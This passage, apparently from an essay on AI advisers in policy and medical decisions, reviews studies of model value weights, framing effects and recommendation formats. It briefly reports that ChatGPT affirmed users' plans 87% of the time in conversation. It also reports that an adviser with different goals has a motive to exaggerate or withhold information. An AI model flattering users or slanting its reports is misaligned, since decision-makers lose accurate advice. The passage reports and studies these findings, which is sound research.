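The feasible set contains every p for which this distance is at most κ. This limit depends on the question and on how the developer trained the model. To reverse the usual recommendation, the minister has to bring p below one half, so κ must be at least d(½, p₀). If the model normally recommends open schools 90% of the time, that minimum is ½ ln(0.5/0.9) + ½ ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. At 99%, it is about 1.61. The recommendation is then about three times as hard to reverse by this measure, although the model's usual answers look almost the same.

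Nobody outside the developer can observe κ, so Park tested whether models changed their recommendations under pressure. In one of 20 scenarios, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Park asked each question 50 times in neutral words, then again with added text about shareholders' returns, a financial crisis or competition, all of which favoured the less cautious option.

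One comparison tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after its developer's final training. Before that training, it favoured the cautious option in 10 of the 20 scenarios, and pressure reversed its recommendation in 67% of the tests that started from a cautious answer. Afterwards, it favoured caution in 19 scenarios, and pressure reversed its cautious recommendation in 8.8% of tests. Among the commercial models, GPT-5 mini reversed its recommendation in 25% of tests and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.7%.

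These figures make the untrained model look more responsive than it was. It started close to an even split, so a little pressure could change the majority. Under pressure, its average share of cautious answers fell from 58% to 43% before training and from 92% to 82% after. GPT-5 mini's share fell further, from 100% to 74%. Training had a clearer effect on the model's starting share than on how far that share fell. But a manager who acts on the recommendation sees only the option that comes out ahead, which changed far less often after training.

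Park also asked the two versions of Llama to rank five groups in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. Before the final training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. Afterwards it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The rankings treated the groups about as unequally as before (Park's measure went from 0.32 to 0.30). Training had replaced one set of priorities with another, and a firm that adopted either version would have got priorities it had not chosen.

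### Weights on health, money and liberty

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) studied choices closer to those in an epidemic. They gave 50 medical dilemmas to 12 models and 25 American physicians. In one, the doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against the patient's will. From the choices, the researchers inferred how much weight each respondent put on four principles: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and treating people justly.

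Of the four principles, respect for the patient's wishes, or autonomy, is the closest to liberty. The physicians' combined choices implied a weight of 43.7% on it, compared with between 6.1% and 12.8% for GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro. The other eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were within the range of differences among the physicians. These percentages are rough. When other physicians reassessed which principles each option served, the full order of the four principles stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The finding that GPT, Grok and Sonar Pro were the furthest from the physicians held up better.

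The models' answers also varied much less than the physicians'. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. In 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. Its written answer usually mentioned values on both sides before recommending an option, so a reader could take the balanced explanation as a sign that the choice was open. Even when Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of answers recommended one option. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can see another doctor, but a hospital that uses one model gives every patient advice based on the same priorities.

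Models also differ in how they weigh money against discomfort. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) reports the minimum payment at which six models would accept a wait, a long walk, hunger or pain on a user's behalf. Claude and GPT-4o set considerably higher minimums than Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek. Two ministries might disagree only because they used different assistants to weigh lost income against the discomfort of restrictions.

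By contrast, models from different companies leaned the same way on public spending. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok each divided the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas. Compared with actual spending, all four gave much less to pensions, somewhat less to health and families, and more to housing and employment. The difference doesn't show that the models were wrong, since a government may spend heavily on pensions because it promised to or because pensioners vote. But an official who checked one model against another would have found the same leaning and might have taken it for confirmation.

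Developers didn't necessarily choose these weights. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some differences to the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. When asked about the greatest thing ever, Llama models leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma models towards "Love" in all 21 comparisons between the two families. A preference for a word is weak evidence of how a model would advise on a lockdown, but it suggests that developers can pass on values unintentionally.

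Letting users state how much weight to give each value only partly keeps the adviser's values out of its advice. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system in which users can set the weight on any value to zero. This removes the value's direct influence, but the underlying model may still favour it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody can specify their preferences in advance for every decision they delegate. When the user's instructions don't cover a decision, the model falls back on its own attitude to risk.

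### When fixed values are wanted

Some of this rigidity is deliberate, with good reason. The crisis added to the food factory scenario is that the firm will probably go bankrupt within months unless it saves money. That makes stopping production more costly, but it doesn't make the food safer. If a manager could get a recommendation to carry on just by mentioning bankruptcy, customers would bear the risk without having any say. People expect human professionals to keep to some limits under pressure too. Chandak and colleagues note that society trusts doctors with value judgements because medical ethics binds them.

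Park accepts that safety limits are necessary, but observes that a limit tight enough to block harmful recommendations can also block legitimate ones. For example, a hospital might have a legal duty to ration a scarce treatment by clinical criteria, and find that its model won't endorse this because it was trained to avoid discrimination. The two commercial models never reversed a recommendation on physical safety or honesty, as most people would want. On harm to third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed its recommendation in seven of nine tests and Claude Haiku 4.5 in one, so their developers evidently set different limits.

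A fixed rule against trading away safety is also much less useful in an epidemic than in a factory. An adviser that refused to accept any extra death for the sake of schooling or income would give the same advice as one who counts only deaths, but perhaps with no other adviser to argue for the schools.

It makes sense to fix how an adviser behaves towards the decider, because an assistant that won't lie to a minister or help a firm conceal contamination still leaves both free to decide. But fixing how much weight it gives safety in a policy choice takes part of the decision away from the people who answer for it. Some cases are in between. The contamination in Park's scenario is still legal, so a model that always recommends stopping is stricter than the law, and the manager should at least know that.

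### What an adviser can still separate

Even if no estimate is completely free of values, an adviser can show the minister where values affect the advice. In the alarm example, the adviser would first state its assumptions that a false alarm costs £3bn and a missed wave leads to 4,000 deaths. It would then report both probabilities of a wave, 30% without the patients who came in for something else and 55% with them. Finally, it would work out how much preventing a death must be worth to justify raising the alarm, which is more than £1.75m at 30% and more than about £0.6m at 55%.

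Under either figure, a minister who uses the workplace-safety regulator's £2.26m should act, and one who uses £0.3m should wait. The method of counting patients matters only to a minister whose value lies between £0.6m and £1.75m, who therefore has a good reason to ask the adviser about it.

A language model can produce this kind of answer, but asking it which values it used is a poor check. Chandak and colleagues cite several studies in which models' choices did not match the values they stated. The user can learn more by changing the question. If the minister doubles the figure for the cost of a false alarm and the recommendation stays the same, either the change was too small to cross the threshold or the model isn't using the figure. Working through the formula will show which. Park recommends that organisations run such tests on their own decisions before they rely on a model. They should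 also repeat the tests after every update, because new training can change a model's priorities even if the customer's instructions don't change.

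## How the framing of advice changes decisions

An adviser who has separated the estimates from the values still has to put the estimates into words. In the worked example, the adviser could tell the minister that five times as many people die under D, voluntary measures, as under A, strict closure. The adviser could also say that 99.90% of people survive under D and 99.98% under A. Both statements come from the same figures, but D sounds reckless in the first and almost harmless in the second. A *framing effect* is a change in choice caused by the way someone presents the same facts. If these effects are large, an adviser who follows the third view and gives no verdict can still steer the minister, perhaps unintentionally.

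### The disease problem

In the best-known experiment on framing, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine an outbreak expected to kill 600 Americans and choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme, although its outcome was the same.

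Either choice is reasonable, since both programmes save 200 people on average and some people dislike risk more than others. But the choice shouldn't depend on whether the description mentions survivors or deaths. The gap of 50 percentage points implies that at least half of the students would have chosen differently if they had read the other version.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, *prospect theory*, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. They tend to compare the outcomes with 600 deaths when they read "saved" and with no deaths when they read "die". Suppose, for illustration, that the value people place on saving n lives is √n. Saving 200 for certain then counts as 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 counts as only 8.2, so people prefer certainty. If n deaths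 feel as bad as √n, 400 certain deaths count as 20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths counts as 16.3, so people prefer the gamble.

The adviser in the worked example also has to choose a reference point. It can describe the same difference as 8,000 lives saved by strict closure (A) compared with voluntary measures (D), or as 8,000 additional deaths under D compared with A.

Conditional wording can mislead in a similar way. Most people told Tversky and Kahneman that they preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75. But they preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. In another version, there was a 10% chance that a particular virus carried the disease, and lives were at risk only if it did. The overall chances were again 10% and 8%, but people chose as if the 75 deaths were certain. An adviser who writes that a plan will cause 75 deaths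 "if the new variant arrives" should therefore also give the overall risk.

People also choose badly when they make related decisions separately. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two choices. 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Most students therefore ended up with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would together have given them a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether they win or lose. When another 86 people were shown the two combinations, all chose the better one. A minister who settles health measures in the morning and economic measures in the afternoon could likewise end up with a package that is worse than another available one however things turn out, even though each half looked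 sensible.

### How well the effect has held up

In the original experiment, the change of wording multiplied the odds of choosing the certain programme by about nine, which is an unusually large effect. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, known as the Many Labs project, later repeated the disease problem and 12 other experiments on 36 samples of people. The effect appeared again, but the wording multiplied the odds by only about three. In *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, the factor was about 3.5.

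One objection is that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". Joe and Leif (2013) tested this objection in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, and found that the framing effect persists with more precise wording.

Evidence for the framing effect is weaker in the version of the problem closest to a real decision. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans from the autumn of 2020. Respondents imagined they were in charge of their state's COVID-19 policy and were told that ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. They then chose between two ways of loosening the rules, with the same numbers as in the original problem. Choices under the gain and loss wordings differed by only about five percentage points, which could be chance.

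Gaines is cautious about concluding that people ignore wording when the decision is serious, because most of the other experiments run in 2020 found effects at least as large as the Many Labs project did. Respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID-19 also showed a larger gap, of about 20 points, though there were too few of them to be sure. The new gain version repeated that 200 would survive out of "those 600 people", which may have reminded readers of the other 400. Gaines doubts that this explains the result, because the loss version differed more from the original.

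Some respondents in Gaines's survey read both descriptions, 400 deaths and 200 lives saved. Druckman had proposed this combined version in *Evaluating framing effects* as a baseline for measuring how much each single wording changes people's choices. But these respondents chose the certain option more often than either group that read only one description. Giving both descriptions may be the fairest wording available, but it won't necessarily produce choices halfway between those produced by each alone.

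### Doctors' wording and doctors' recommendations

Expertise does little to protect people from framing effects. McNeil et al. (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living rather than the chance of dying.

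More people also chose surgery when the researchers named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the probability of surviving to various dates. These changes alter the information people receive as well as the wording. An average and a set of probabilities are different summaries of the same data, and each leaves something out. An adviser makes a similar choice when describing the economic cost of a lockdown as £500 per inhabitant. The average hides that some people lose nothing and others lose their business.

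A direct recommendation can also influence a decision by itself. *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions* (Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues, 2002) describes a study in which 102 volunteers made hypothetical medical choices where one treatment was obviously better for their health. Depending on the scenario, the physician recommended that treatment, recommended against it, or made no recommendation. The recommendations significantly influenced people's choices and led some of them away from the treatment they could see was better.

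Studies of real patients point the same way. *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions* (Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2017) found that among 257 men with early prostate cancer, doctors' recommendations affected treatment more than the men's own preferences did. Peter Ubel, who worked on both studies, described similar figures to an audience of doctors, according to the medical news site MDedge. Of 118 men who wanted only monitoring before they saw the doctor, 46% had treatment instead, the same share as among 119 men with no preference. These men were not part of a randomised trial, and doctors may have had medical reasons to recommend treatment to some who hoped to avoid it. Still, if preferences had mattered much, the two shares should have differed.

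### Instructions and descriptions from an AI system

The usual reply to such findings is that advisers should describe the situation and leave the decision to the person they advise. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or the police. They were supposed to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

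People who decided alone showed no clear bias. Others received advice from GPT-2, an early language model that the team had deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for black and Muslim men. Some of them received the advice worded as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", while others received the same output worded as a description, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence".

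When the advice was framed as instructions, the clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslims as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. At the first of those odds ratios, a clinician who sent the police to half of the white men would send them to about 61% of similar black men. The instructions affected the non-experts about as much. When the advice was framed as descriptions, neither group showed a clear bias.

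But descriptions also weakened good advice. Adam and colleagues found that a recommendation from an unbiased version of the model to call the police raised non-experts' odds of doing so by a factor of 2.87, while a descriptive flag from the same model had no clear effect. Clinicians responded to flags from the unbiased model and ignored flags from the biased one. They may have noticed that the biased model raised too many alarms, although the difference between the two results is uncertain. For most readers, descriptions seem to work by reducing the adviser's influence, whether or not the advice is sound.

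A description can also favour one goal. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that systems which only supply evidence leave people to decide how to use it, but still aren't free of values. A flag for violence draws attention to the danger to ambulance crews but not to the danger that armed police may pose to a man who isn't violent, though the decision involved both.

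### Moral advice from ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) studied advice on a choice between values. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for or against the sacrifice depending on how they phrased the question.

Each of 1,851 Americans then read one of these answers and a version of the trolley problem. In one version, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person, and in the other, by pushing a stranger into its path. The analysis covers only the 767 people who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, so the results describe fairly attentive readers. Their judgements followed the advice they happened to receive. In the version with the stranger, the majority view depended on which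 advice people had read. Telling people that the adviser was a chatbot made almost no difference.

In addition, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements they thought they would have made also differed depending on which advice they had read, so many must have been wrong. A minister who feels uninfluenced by a briefing may also be wrong.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, on both moral and non-moral decisions. But advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect, and decisions based on negative emotions were hard to change.

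ChatGPT's early advice was inconsistent, so it at least pushed different users in different directions. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, later versions more readily recommend sacrificing one person to save five, so they are more likely to push users in the same direction.

### What an adviser leaves out and what it puts first

When handling outside objectives, an adviser mostly decides whether to mention them and how prominently. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, discusses this as *emphasis framing*, which highlights some of the relevant considerations. For example, an adviser might present government help for the poor as a humanitarian act or as public spending. *Equivalency framing*, by contrast, describes the same content in two ways, as in the disease problem.

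Learning about a policy's drawbacks can be a good reason to change one's mind, which makes bias in emphasis harder to prove than bias in wording. People are inconsistent if they respond differently to "200 saved" and "400 die" when both describe the same outcome, but nobody can say exactly how prominent schooling should be in advice on an epidemic. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) faces the same difficulty. It measures how often models include an AI-related option in their top five recommendations for investments, degrees, careers and start-ups, and how high they rank it. It calls the result a measure of prominence, not bias, because no authoritative list specifies how often AI should appear. Researchers could use the same method to measure how often assistants mention schools when asked about infections, and how far down the answer.

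An adviser who wants a different outcome from the decider has a motive to leave things out. In a standard economic model, an epidemic has some severity x between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The minister wants restrictions of strength x, and the adviser, who cares more about deaths, wants x + 0.1. Only the adviser knows x, though the minister knows about the difference in aims. If the minister believed exact reports, the adviser would exaggerate them, so exact reports aren't credible. The most the adviser can credibly say is whether x is above or below 0.3:

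- If the adviser reports a mild epidemic, the minister assumes that x is between 0 and 0.3 and sets restrictions at the midpoint, 0.15.
- If the adviser reports a severe one, the minister sets them at 0.65, the midpoint between 0.3 and 1.
- When x is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65. Above that point the adviser prefers to report a severe epidemic, and below it a mild one, so both reports are honest.

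If the two aims differed by only 0.02, the adviser could credibly distinguish five levels of severity, but if they differed by 0.25 or more, the minister could learn nothing from the reports. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses this theory to test how much language models reveal when their assigned goal differs from the user's. Someone who doesn't know that the goals differ is worse off than the minister in the theoretical model, because they will believe an exaggerated report.

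The order of information in an answer can also matter. People tend to rely too much on the first information they receive, which psychologists call *anchoring*. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) points out that search engines put their AI summaries at the top of the page, where anchoring is most likely. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read an AI summary either before or after a set of user reviews. The summary had more influence on their attitudes and intention to buy when it came first, presumably because people who read the reviews first had already formed an opinion. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

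The order of options doesn't always have a clear effect on people's choices. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a product's place in the list changed the choices of a comparison group of human shoppers by only about four percentage points, which could be chance.

An AI system can affect a choice without describing the options. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people two boxes. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if a system had predicted that the person would take only B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were fixed before people chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. When people believed that a random device had filled box B, 15% took only B. When they believed that an AI system had predicted their choice, 42% to 45% did, though nobody had told them what the prediction was or whether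 such predictions were accurate.

In a follow-up with everyday scenarios, predictions attributed to human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions attributed to AI. This is only indirect evidence about advice, because payment in the experiment depended on the prediction. But it gives an assistant a reason not to tell a minister which option it expects the minister to choose.

### A study in which advice changed nothing

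In a preregistered experiment in November 2026, people did not do whatever an AI system suggested. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery with a real £97 prize and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some had no advice.

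The participants rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. ChatGPT wrote about eight times as many words and gave reasons far more often. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The advisers' suggestions partly explain this. When they named an amount, ChatGPT suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it adapted to the user, and 87% of the time it affirmed what the person was planning. Tests that question a model in isolation, like several in the previous section, may therefore be a poor guide to the values it expresses in conversation.

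The result counts against the idea that a fluent and trusted assistant automatically changes what people do with real money, and it shows that trust in an adviser is a poor measure of the adviser's influence. It is also a reason for caution about Krügel and colleagues' finding, because that finding concerned opinions about a hypothetical trolley problem.

The experiment by Maier and colleagues is weaker evidence about framing. Krügel and colleagues assigned people to opposite advice, whereas Maier and colleagues let each adviser say what they liked, and most advisers were agreeable. Neither study compared two wordings of the same advice. Maier and colleagues could also have missed a moderate effect. People advised by ChatGPT gave £4.60 less than people who got no advice, but the margin of error runs from about £10 less to £1 more, and £10 is a third of the average donation without advice.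 Finally, most adults have a view on giving money to charity before anyone advises them, so the result may not apply to a minister who has never closed a country's schools and may have no settled view on it.

### The adviser is sensitive to framing too

A minister's wording could change what an AI adviser recommends, even if the minister resisted every framing effect. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's start-up. One version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and another gives a 40% chance that there will not be one. Each decision had four probabilities, from 20% to 80%, and three wordings (positive, negative and neutral), which made 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered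 each prompt separately with "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

The gain and loss wordings produced different answers in 32.4% of cases. In 98.1% of these, one of the two answers was "uncertain", and the rest were reversals between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, followed by "yes" to "uncertain". A test that looked only for complete reversals would have found a change in just 0.6% of cases. The difference between "uncertain" and "no" is important for a minister, because only "uncertain" invites a discussion of what the decision depends on.

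The framing changed 63% of answers from GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the seven models, and between 22% and 33% of answers from each of the others, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may be less affected. The loss wording also led the models to rate the action as riskier, especially when success was unlikely.

Zhang and colleagues then tested two remedies on three of the models, using more natural wording and asking every question three times. One instructed the model to work out both probabilities and ignore the user's phrasing. The other, which they call *probability canonicalization*, rewrites the user's sentence before the model receives it, so both versions of the start-up question contain the same statement, that the probability of a positive outcome is 60% and the probability of no positive outcome is 40%.

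| Comparison | Share of answers that differed |
|---|---|
| Gain wording against loss wording | 34.2% |
| The same, with an instruction to ignore the wording | 22.8% |
| The same, after rewriting both into the standard form | 6.7% |
| One wording, asked repeatedly | 7.1% |

Rewriting the questions in a standard form removed the effect, leaving only the variation that appears when someone asks these models the same question twice. This is not very surprising, because the two questions are identical after rewriting. The models are still as sensitive to wording as before, and the standard form still mentions success first. The researchers also acknowledge that consistent advice can be wrong. The remedy is still useful because it is easy to apply and works much better than telling the model to be careful.

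Wording can also change a model's probabilities while barely changing its choices. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave the disease problem to Jev, a model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities for other software to use. Jev chose the certain programme in every response to the gain wording and 97% of responses to the loss wording, but the loss wording raised the probability it gave the risky programme by about 34 points. In a rewritten version of the problem, the loss wording lowered that probability by about 11 points. Software that acts only when a probability passes a threshold could therefore behave differently depending on the wording, and nobody could predict the direction of the change from the original problem.

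The experiments on generating weights showed that models also respond to order. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, 13 of 17 models were sensitive to the order of two products even when the products matched in other respects. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that Gemma 4, an open model from Google, favoured the first document it read in all ten conditions. The size of this preference varied about fivefold with small changes to the prompt, so a user can't determine how much order matters from a single test.

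### Presenting several objectives fairly

For an adviser whose answer covers outside objectives, the practical rule these results best support is to give both halves of every figure, such as deaths and survivors or successes and failures. Replacing percentages with counts is not enough. In *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, people chose between two drugs, and changing from positive to negative wording still changed many choices when the figures were given as counts such as "4 of 10". An adviser can apply the same rule to the question it receives. If a minister asks how many lives a closure would save, the adviser can first restate the question to also ask how many people would still die.

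Each criterion should also get the same kind of detail. If the adviser describes crowded hospital wards and then mentions "some disruption to schooling", the minister will probably give more weight to the wards. None of these experiments tests this rule directly, but it follows from the evidence that people respond to whatever an adviser makes prominent. For the worked example, an answer that follows both rules might read:

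> Out of ten million people, 2,000 die under A, 4,000 under B and 10,000 under D, so at least 99.9% survive under every option. Pupils attend none of the 40 school days under A, 30 under B and 35 under D, and miss the rest. The country loses £9bn of output under A, £5bn under B and £2bn under D, or £900, £500 and £200 per person. These figures leave out liberty, which A restricts most and D least.

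This answer gives totals for all three options, so none of them serves as the baseline. It should also include the remaining output, but the table doesn't give that figure. Health and economic measures belong in the same answer, because people who decide on them separately can miss a better combination.

An adviser can phrase advice as an instruction or a description, depending on how much influence the advice deserves. An instruction such as "Close the schools" suits advice that the adviser could defend on every criterion. If an estimate might be wrong, or covers only infections, describing the estimated effect of closing schools is safer, though the decision-maker may then pay too little attention to a good estimate.

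No order is neutral, and the answer above still lists deaths first. A minister with time can read the departments' own evidence before the assistant's summary, as the results of *First Impressions* suggest. If the assistant will also recommend an option, it can work through the question again with schooling listed first, and tell the minister if its recommendation changes.

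## Whether people decide better with a recommendation or with options

The experiments on framing show that advice can change people's choices, but most don't show whether the choices got better. People who hold the second view expect a recommendation to improve choices, while those who hold the third expect a list of options to work better because they think a recommendation tempts the decider to stop thinking. One of the most direct tests of these predictions comes from intensive care.

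### Doctors treating sepsis

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which a patient's blood pressure can collapse. Doctors have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. For the preregistered experiment in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 American critical care physicians written descriptions of real patients with complex conditions. Each physician decided at least four of the six cases, choosing among 14 to 16 treatment plans for the next four hours.

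The advice came from an AI system that finds the 100 most similar past patients and recommends the plan after which the fewest of them died. The team first tested it on the records of 6,928 patients and estimated that its recommendations were better overall than what the patients' own doctors had done. This advantage seemed to disappear in complex cases, where doctors would most want help, and the drop was statistically clear on two of the four measures of complexity.

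The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice. Five specialists had already rated every plan from 1 to 7, and a choice counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient had a higher rating.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
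|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only statistically significant difference in the observed results was that physicians who saw a recommendation chose better than those who saw options to avoid. Those who saw a recommendation also chose better than those who saw options to consider or no advice, but these differences could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any of the three kinds of advice was better than none. Even the first difference was only just significant in the team's preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings (p = 0.049, compared with 0.002 for the share of optimal choices).

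More surprisingly, physicians who saw the recommendations did much better (56.3%) than the recommendations alone would have done (31.8%), even though the recommendations were worse than the physicians' own judgement. The advice did influence them. They chose the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was about as large when the advice was poor as when it was good. But when it was poor, they also tended to choose a neighbouring plan, for instance by accepting the recommended fluids and changing the vasopressors, and these plans were optimal far more often than plans further from the recommendation.

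Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They think a single recommendation that conflicts with a doctor's own view makes the doctor look at the patient again and then move part of the way towards the recommendation. A list takes more effort to interpret and draws attention away from the patient. One physician wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

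This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The team decided to analyse neighbouring plans only after collecting the data. The increase in neighbouring plans under poor advice could be due to chance, although it differed clearly from the decrease under good advice. Only seven physicians, five of whom had seen a recommendation, wrote that the AI had made them think harder.

The experiment is also a limited test of the third view. Its options were the two or three treatments with the lowest estimated risk of death, and all served one goal, the patient's survival. This made them closer to a longer recommendation than to an account of what each option gains and loses. The result is evidence against giving someone a bare list, but a minister who reads about options A, B and D also learns how they differ in deaths, output and schooling.

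### How the length of a list affects choices

A list of options can influence people's decisions even without a recommendation. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) presented 402 American doctors with two invented patients, one with hip pain and one with back pain. The doctors could keep to the current plan or choose a suggested alternative that included a different painkiller. They left the current plan in 44% of decisions when the list had one alternative and in 62% when it had two or more. In a well-known earlier experiment by Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir, adding a second alternative had the opposite effect, reducing the share from 47% to 28%.

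Neither result shows which list led to better care, because Altinger and colleagues deliberately made every plan reasonable. Some of the increase may simply reflect the number of options, since a doctor choosing at random would leave the current plan half the time with one alternative and two-thirds of the time with two. Listing three or four alternatives had no clear effect beyond that of listing two. Still, an adviser who lists strict closure once and partial closure in two slightly different versions may steer the minister towards partial closure.

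### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

The form of advice can change which mistakes people make without changing how many. In Benk and Miller (2026), *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people in the UK looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone. Others saw an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, by itself, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A final group explored the evidence without a recommendation.

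The groups were about equally accurate, but all three groups that saw a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than the unaided group did. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as the unaided group, but took longer than the group that saw only a recommendation (48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9).

Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell true from false from how readily they say "true". Let H be the share of real themes a person accepts and F the share of false themes. Z(H) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share H of the area below it. The two measures are then:

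- ability, d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- threshold, c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

In the experiment, a recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Suppose someone working alone accepts 60% of real themes and 20% of false ones. If their ability to tell the two apart stayed the same, they would accept 67% of real themes and 26% of false ones with a recommendation, and 72% and 31% with a recommendation and an explanation. If half of the themes are real, they would be right about 70% of the time in all three cases.

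In the example of a possible new wave, the right threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed wave, so a lower threshold isn't always worse. A recommendation can therefore change how a minister balances those two mistakes, which is a value judgement, and a test of accuracy would not detect that change. People who knew more about the puzzles judged them better, but their thresholds were no different. They were still members of the public solving word puzzles, so the result may not apply to ministers or doctors.

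Sivaraman and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that a system show its recommendation first and then let the user explore other options. Benk and Miller tested something similar by giving one group both a recommendation and a tool for exploring alternatives. That group's threshold was as low as that of people who saw only the recommendation, so the tool didn't undo the effect. This is another reason for a minister to read the evidence before the recommendation.

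### An adviser that sometimes stays silent

An adviser can also recommend on some decisions and not on others. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or managing debt. Each person chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their mind. The AI always advised one group. For the other, it showed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers told this second group that the AI advised only when it judged its input useful, but they actually picked the two decisions at random. All the advice was sound, and both groups received it on the last two decisions.

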